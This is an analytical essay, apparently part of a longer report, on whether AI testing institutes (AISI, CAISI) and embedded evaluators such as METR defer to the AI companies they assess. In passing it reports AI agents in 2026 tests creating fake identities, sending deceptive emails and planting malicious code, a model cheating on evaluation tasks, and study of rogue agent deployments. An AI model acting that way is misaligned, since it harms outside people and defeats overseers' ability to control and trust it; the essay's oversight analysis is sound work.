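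An institute can also be careful because it needs the companies' cooperation. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Testers in this position may think badly of a company and keep quiet about it. They would probably be most careful about the company whose next model they most want to see, and much freer in criticizing a model that anyone can download.

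Testers who identified with a company would see its reputation as partly their own. They would make excuses for it in private as well, and would keep doing so even if a law guaranteed their access. No one has published a survey of either institute's staff that uses the accounting researchers' questions about identification, so the evidence has to come from what the institutes do.

### Bad news about named companies

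AISI has become more willing to attach a company's name to a bad result. When it first published test results, in May 2024, it named five models only by colours. That autumn, AISI and its American counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude, and TIME reports that they found the model's safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". If testers were gradually coming to identify with the companies, their published findings should have become vaguer over those months.

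An alarming test result can also help the company. In April 2026 AISI published its tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The result worried people who feared cyberattacks, but it also showed customers that Anthropic had built an extremely capable model. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that warnings about Mythos were "incredible marketing". Findings about weak safeguards are a better test of AISI's independence because a company gains nothing from them.

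AISI produced such a finding about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month, when its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI had been unable to verify the final version, and that this was publicly known when the model was released. Unlike Ruppersberger, who in 2013 vouched for the claim that dozens of attacks had been prevented before his committee had the files, AISI did not vouch for a fix it had not checked.

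AISI also declines on principle to certify any model as safe because, Irving explained, the science of testing was not strong enough to rule out every danger. A company can still benefit from mentioning in its launch documents that AISI tested a model, since many readers will assume that the model passed. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned AISI's testing in launch documents in 2024.

In November 2026 AISI criticised the whole industry's methods. At the end of the month its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported AISI as saying that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. AISI has a good record of publishing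 unfavourable findings. CAISI's record was good at first, but it has since stopped publishing.

### The incidents of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during safety tests. In one case OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Soon afterwards, on 28 July, the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine cybersecurity test, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet.

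AISI had run the test 122 times with several models, and agents had done this in ten of them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing software, sent deceptive emails and tried to plant malicious code in a real project. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

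AISI published all this on 4 August, a week after it noticed the problem, and named both models. That is hard to reconcile with deference. It also asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, and said it had run the test under deliberately permissive conditions. OpenAI similarly said that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use.

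The resemblance is weak evidence that AISI was protecting the companies, because the point was true. AISI had connected the models to the internet, switched off the companies' cyber safeguards and not told the models to stay offline. The failure was partly its own, so its call for nuance protected AISI at least as much as Anthropic. An overseer whose test goes wrong has a stake in how people judge it, much as the committee leaders of 2013 had a stake in a program they had approved.

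AISI's comment on the companies' own incidents was more general. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports AISI's view that the cases together suggested the risks from AI were shifting from people misusing it toward agents exceeding their permitted scope. This was a serious warning about the technology, but it did not single out OpenAI's precautions in the Hugging Face case for blame. AISI was badly placed to do so because it had itself just let agents operate freely on the internet.

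### When a company holds a model back

AISI has said much less when companies deny it early access. In the spring of 2024, reporters found that most leading developers had not yet given it the access they had promised Sunak. Google later confirmed that it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in 2025 before giving it to AISI. The best-known protest came from 60 British parliamentarians, who accused Google of breaking its safety commitments.

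Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, although American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the *Financial Times* as saying this was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an earlier case. The public may not know of every case, since neither AISI nor the companies publish a list.

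Anthropic gave no reason for keeping its latest Claude model from UK pre-release testing. Officials told the *Financial Times* anonymously that they were concerned, but the government's public response was warm. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The officials' private complaint suggests that they had not come to identify with Anthropic. They apparently kept it out of the official statement, as people do when they need the other side's cooperation.

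The decision came four weeks after AISI had publicly attributed most of the July actions to Mythos 5. If Anthropic was punishing AISI for that, the case would show how testers in a voluntary system learn to keep quiet. But Anthropic had also paused some outside cybersecurity tests after the incident to tighten its controls, and it was restricting Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. Ticong points out that the same kind of restriction had not stopped AISI from testing Mythos 5. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

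About three weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1, it became clear that the US government, as well as the companies, could cut off AISI's access to models. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so the policy either allowed British testing after American testing or was less consistent than the official claimed. AISI regained access after 17 days.

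The clearest sign of deference in AISI's record is its silence about models that companies released without giving it access, and the best explanation is that it depends on those companies. Confidentiality is a poor excuse for this silence because, although a test result may contain secrets, disclosing that AISI had no access to a model would not help an attacker. AISI's agreements might forbid it to discuss access, but then its officials accepted a term that hides exactly the cases in which voluntary testing fails.

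### Chinese and American models

CAISI has treated Chinese and American models very differently in public. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with "Shortcomings and Risks" in the headline. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI published another evaluation on 1 May 2026, this time of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

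Four days later, NIST announced the new agreements with American companies and said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It gave none of the results. A reader of CAISI's reports would therefore learn a lot about the weaknesses of Chinese models and little about those of American ones, even if every published figure were correct. The reader would be like a legislator who hears only about the cases an agency has picked for her.

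CAISI's supporters in Congress liked the emphasis on China. In a letter released in June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised CAISI for publicising how Chinese models compared with American ones, so that businesses could avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also wanted CAISI to be able to keep publishing its research in general.

CAISI's mandate would produce this pattern, but so would its dependence on American developers. CAISI can test DeepSeek's models without permission because their weights are public, but it sees unreleased American models only if their makers agree. Those agreements presumably also protect the makers' trade secrets. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a partial comparison, because it depends on the same American companies but has no instruction to promote American technology. Its study of cyber capabilities found that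 DeepSeek V4-Pro and another leading open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so the finding was favorable to the Chinese developers.

That difference makes the mandate the more likely explanation for CAISI's emphasis, although AISI was measuring hacking skill and CAISI's harshest findings concerned safeguards. CAISI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing a full report on an open-weight American model. It wouldn't need any company's permission, so dependence on companies couldn't explain a gentler standard.

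### Staff who come from the companies

Both institutes draw on a small pool of experts, many of whom have worked for the companies. AISI hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Irving had worked at both, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. People also move from government to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, and later that year Sunak, who had founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

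These moves raise the same worry about career hopes that Beim had about bank examiners. A tester who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years might prefer not to embarrass it now. Bauer's finding that auditors can quickly identify with a client whose values they share is also relevant, because many people at AISI and in the companies' safety teams entered the field with the same fears about AI.

However, the moves are weak evidence of how anyone behaved. AISI pays less than the companies do, and a researcher who took a pay cut to leave one may have done so because she distrusted it. She may also know where its weaknesses are. Nobody has published a comparison of findings by testers who came from the companies and testers who did not, so there is no evidence either way about whether these ties affect the institutes' work.

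### Promotional work

CAISI's official mandate includes promoting American AI companies. It represents their interests abroad by resisting foreign regulation, and it is their main contact in the US government. This gives it a reason not to embarrass them, whatever its individual testers think.

AISI has fewer such tasks, but it belongs to a government that wants the companies' investment. By May 2026 Leung was advising the prime minister on AI while serving as AISI's chief technology officer. Holding both roles could help AISI's warnings reach the prime minister, or it could let the government's hopes for the economy influence AISI. AISI also reportedly has a role in the Sovereign AI fund, through which the government backs British AI companies. Advising the fund on technical risks would be close to AISI's ordinary work, but helping to choose investments would give AISI a stake in some companies'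 success. That stake would affect only part of its work, because most of the models it is known for testing come from American developers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to go further in this direction by helping British firms that test and audit AI become trusted suppliers, in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this would require a political decision to widen AISI's remit. The change would make AISI less reliant on early access to American models, but would also give it an interest in the testing industry's reputation. Judged by this sign, CAISI is designed to defer to companies, while there is little evidence about AISI.

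### Collin Burns and pressure from the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that he was pushed out after four days. According to MeriTalk's summary, the *Washington Post* reported that this came after the White House realised he used to work for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The Commerce Department was less specific in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), saying that it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still in the hiring process.

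The removal of a former Anthropic employee as head of CAISI is better evidence of political pressure than of company influence. If Anthropic had captured CAISI, it would have welcomed having him in charge. His removal suggests that one AI company was out of favour with the administration, not that the administration was hostile to AI companies in general. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then took the job and resigned within a few months. NIST's director has been acting head since then.

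In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of them. Tech Policy Press called this censorship of a civilian body whose work is supposed to be public-facing. Later in the year the administration asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics told the AP they feared somebody might alter or mute the findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money and attention.

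The administration has not always done what the companies wanted. In June it imposed export restrictions that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most sensitive models, though a White House official said participation was voluntary. OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding and support. A company might do that because it wants a competent tester, or because it prefers a friendly tester to a regulator.

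CAISI's silence since June is not evidence that its staff defer to the companies, because they may have written severe reports that nobody outside the government can read. But such reports don't inform the public, and a company with a weak model benefits from the silence no matter who ordered it.

### What confidentiality can explain

There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. If AISI published a working jailbreak before the company had fixed the flaw, anyone could use it. Reports on unreleased models may also reveal trade secrets. In the United States, some of the material is classified because Trump's executive order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills and let the NSA director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

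TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them. Security is a convincing reason to delay results and leave out technical detail, but a less convincing reason never to say whether a company fixed a serious problem, since AISI could answer yes or no after the repair. AISI has since become more open. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests to describe how models' capabilities were changing, but the public can't learn from industry-wide trends which company ignored a warning.

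Parliament has had some trouble checking whether AISI defers to the companies it tests. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, rebuked AISI for taking almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and then proposing a date when members would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". A late reply is more likely to be due to a busy office than to loyalty to AI companies. But Sagar's worry about secret overseers applies here, because legislators who can't question AISI have little chance of noticing whether it has become too accommodating.

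### What voluntary access has achieved

The institutes' defenders argue that partnership has given testers access that no current law could. Anthropic says it gave AISI and CAISI several early versions of its "constitutional classifiers", which detect and block jailbreaks. Government testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and the company used the results to strengthen the system. AISI's testers also received models at several stages of development, unreleased versions, and internal security information.

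This account comes from Anthropic, which had reason to make the arrangement look productive. But it is consistent with what AISI has published about weak safeguards. Testers who see a system while its makers are still changing it can prevent harm that later inspectors could only record. Beim's remark that a confrontational bank examiner gets only the data also supports the argument, since an AI company under a legal order might hand over only a finished model.

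The critics reply that companies can ignore what the testers find. OpenAI was free to release GPT-5.5 without letting AISI confirm the repair, and Transformer objected that the public had only the company's word that the final safeguards worked. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, focused instead on the United States, which he expected to treat its lead in AI increasingly as a security asset. He thought a British strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years was "unserious".

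A law requiring tests before a model goes on sale in Britain would remove AISI's main reason for staying quiet when a company refuses testing, although the US government could still object to sharing American models. A similar American law would do much less for CAISI's independence. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations after it had completed more than 40.

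## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

Because CAISI is part of the government, officials could order it to stop publishing. They can't simply give that order to a nonprofit evaluator, but a nonprofit depends on the companies' cooperation as much as AISI does. In the autumn of 2026, a few outside evaluators began working inside the companies, some with access close to an employee's. They are in much the same position as on-site bank examiners, except that they were not placed there by law.

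### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", citing as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The first team came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It would let evaluators see such material and share their evidence and conclusions.

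*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions.

A bank cannot send its examiners home, but Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could send METR's staff home if they "don't play nice", and that the staff would know this.

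Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests whether models deceive their developers), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' inner workings). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Each assessor sees the information that OpenAI agrees is needed for a particular assessment. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

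Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Its team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove information merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it another way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning, but no document records this and OpenAI declines to attest to it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions, but it could not report the warning.

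METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can choose what to look for within that run, so it is better placed than a legislator who hears only an agency's summary. But the assessment would not cover anything that went wrong in a smaller run.

Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Because Goodfire mainly serves OpenAI's staff, it is more a consultant than an overseer, though its work may well make OpenAI's models safer.

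### METR's account of its own compromises

The best evidence that evaluators make allowances for companies comes from METR itself. In February and March 2026, before its team joined Anthropic, it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

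In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and acknowledged that this had affected the design of the exercise and some smaller judgement calls. METR let any company leave silently before approving the release of its information. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

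Most careful writers would leave out a claim that is both weak and irrelevant. Leaving it out would be a sign of deference only if METR kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies, and METR's account does not show whether it did.

Undisclosed withdrawal is more worrying. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst monitoring withdrew halfway through, the published report would describe four fairly careful companies, and readers would not know about the other two. METR's readers cannot tell whether anything like this happened in the pilot.

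METR stood by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR's explanation also suggests that it made concessions because it depended on the companies. Evaluators who identified with the companies would be less likely to notice their own concessions, let alone publish a list of them.

The next month, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, on stricter terms. METR disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. In a footnote, METR said there was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

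The post was not especially favorable to the model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR's main measurement estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither number. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

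METR also called it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It added that it might worry more if future models seemed better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The first remark could be read as an excuse for OpenAI, but an evaluator looking for ways to praise the company would probably not have said in advance that a cleaner result could worry it.

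The companies' powers over METR's publications varied a good deal during the year:

| METR publication in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Leave silently, redact or anonymise its information, but not block the report | Companies removed some supporting detail |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | Withhold approval | No change to conclusions or tone |
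| Review of Anthropic's claims about misaligned models, 20 October | Veto or redact | No redactions; minor changes of wording and method |
| Assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress, 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, days after Anthropic announced the new terms, but they explained in it that they had started work under the old ones.

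Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, when it had a veto, and a great deal in November, when METR had employee-like access. This does not show that the veto was harmless, because the October review drew only on Anthropic's internal version of one report, while the November team had seen far more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. An evaluator facing a veto may also leave out whatever it expects the company to object to, so that the company has nothing to redact.

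### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest case against the charge of deference. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do the research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse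 individual requests and that METR neither requested nor received access to unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The estimate rested partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'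 models.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate was accurate, a researcher who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

### Whether METR contradicted Anthropic

According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's figure of about two measures something different, so it does not contradict Anthropic's statement. A contradiction would have been good evidence of METR's independence.

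Anthropic compared its research with what that research would have been without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's earlier progress, whatever had caused the change. Hiring more researchers would therefore raise METR's figure but not Anthropic's. METR also measured progress two months later than Anthropic did.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase in the rate of progress, which allows a rough estimate of how much AI is multiplying progress. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other factors for 0.2. Without AI, the rate would now be 1.2, so AI is multiplying progress by 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7. That is below two, as Anthropic had told the public. If the new rate were 3, the multiplier would be about 2.1, and if it were 1.3, about 1.2. These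 estimates are probably somewhat low because they leave out the small contribution AI was already making in the earlier period.

METR disagreed with Anthropic in a review it published on the same day. Anthropic had let METR read the private version of its August report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

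The wording mattered because Anthropic's August report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, defined its warning threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached this threshold, though it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

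This criticism is better evidence of independence than the headline figure, because Anthropic had much less to gain from hearing that its public wording was less informative than it should have been. The doubling, which AP (2026) reported, was not obviously bad news for Anthropic. Amodei had already warned in September that AI was speeding up the building of its successors, and investors might be glad to hear that a company's products were improving twice as fast. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

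### METR before and after it moved in

METR had criticised Anthropic before, which allows a rough comparison over time. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to Anthropic's heavy use of a staff survey, because the sample was small and people answer such questions poorly. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

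By July METR had argued in a note that AI was plausibly giving Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than two. METR was therefore already inclined to think the speed-up was large before its team started work in August, and the team's findings in November were consistent with that view. If months of close contact had persuaded METR to adopt Anthropic's view, its November review should have been less critical than its May one. The November review was less critical about the overall risk, on which METR agreed with Anthropic, but METR still disputed whether Anthropic's models had stayed below the warning threshold.

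The comparison is limited because the two reviews covered different reports, and the August report may have been better argued. METR's *Updates* also records that one of its staff had spent three weeks that spring testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, so METR already had some familiarity with the company in May. Eleven weeks is too short to show the slow attachment that the NRC feared in its resident inspectors, though it is long enough for the quick identification that Bauer found among auditors.

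### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR wrote in November that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about the division.

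According to Brinsa, McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but argued that the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up. That is a serious argument even for people who care only about safety, since anyone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly has a reason to want those details kept from Anthropic's rivals. The argument is weaker for the abandoned check on computing power, because a rough split between safety and capabilities would not teach a rival much about training models.

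METR was able to object. It told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The intelligence committee leaders of 2013 rarely admitted how much they were asking the public to take on trust.

However, openness about missing evidence is a poor substitute for the evidence. Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Under this standard, outside scientists should have to trust evaluators only not to lie outright, and should otherwise be able to form their own views from the published evidence. If evaluators published their methods and data, people could tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring "overly-friendly"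 ones. The November assessment fell short of that standard because nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check its most important judgements.

### Gyges's case against METR

Some critics think METR was too close to Anthropic long before its staff began working inside the company. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

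The essay also traces METR's funding. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million through a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspected there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but conceded that there was no proof.

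METR's policies partly address this. METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest. It also secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so a $10 million grant matters less to it than it once would have. But a ban on employees' donations does not necessarily keep out money from the company's investors. METR also accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars.

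Gyges insisted that this was not regulatory capture, because METR had never been independent enough for anyone to capture it. That is an argument from selection, and it implies that METR would have been easy on Anthropic from the start, whether or not its staff worked inside the company. The critical review in May counts against this, and so does METR's record with the two companies' monitoring systems. METR staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's system in the spring and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another three testing OpenAI's later in the year, and they reported new vulnerabilities in both. These short descriptions don't show whether METR judged equally serious problems at the two companies equally harshly, which is the comparison needed to test Gyges's argument.

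Shared assumptions could soften a report more than friendship does. METR's staff and Anthropic's safety researchers both worry mostly about losing control of AI. They could argue about whether the speed-up is 1.7 or 2 and still agree too easily about which risks deserve attention. An evaluator who cared mainly about labour or privacy would probably have asked Anthropic for different records.

Gyges also doubted that an organisation of about 35 people could monitor a company that employs thousands. This objection would hold even if METR's staff disliked Anthropic. A small team, like the staffs of the intelligence committees, depends more on its hosts to tell it where to look.

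METR has not always encouraged people to see it as an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement, described its work with companies as informal pilots and said it had no formal arrangements for access. The warning in the GPT-5.6 Sol post was similar. Much of Gyges's anger was at Amodei for comparing METR to a banking regulator, and that comparison does overstate METR's power, because even a timid bank examiner has the backing of a government, which METR lacks.

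### The evaluators' rules for themselves

Evaluators have tried to set common terms for this work. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, more than a hundred people set out five conditions:

- Evaluators should control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
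- Companies should use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only a few critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should be secure even if they make them.
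- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

The arrangements of that autumn meet these conditions to varying degrees. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions at Anthropic, but the company redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic could defend the redactions as protecting intellectual property, but the loss of most of the key evidence is hard to reconcile with the letter's demand that companies actively help evaluators to be transparent. OpenAI chose several evaluators with different skills, but their access is far narrower than a senior employee's, and Apollo's limits on reporting conversations make frank conversations less useful.

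The signatories included academics, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and staff of METR and Transluce. Evaluators know best what access they need, but they have less reason to write strict rules about their own conflicts of interest.

The letter offers the Forum's longer standard, AEF-1, as an example of suitable terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports large gaps in that standard. AEF-1 covers whether an evaluator currently works for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether she recently left or is discussing a job there. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests in the previous 48 months.

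Bak-Coleman's examples came from the embedded evaluators' work. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had been in talks about a job there, yet the November checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. METR had disclosed the talks elsewhere in the report, explaining that the person had declined an offer and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed the work. In the other case, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR helped with the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention the move.

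The job talks resemble what Beim feared at the New York Fed, where examiners hoped for careers in the industry. The disclosure let readers take the talks into account, and the colleague's review may have caught any bias in the work. It would have been simpler to bar evaluators from discussing jobs with a company while assessing it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) shows that evaluators have also written their own policies, but a policy an evaluator enforces on itself has the same weakness as METR's.

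Charnock and colleagues discuss rotating evaluators and having outsiders review their findings, both of which would depend less on self-reporting. Rotation is hard in such a small field. METR's embedded team is already about a sixth of the staff that Gyges counted, and a replacement might well have the same friends. An outside reviewer would help more if she could read the redacted evidence and did not also hope to work for Anthropic.

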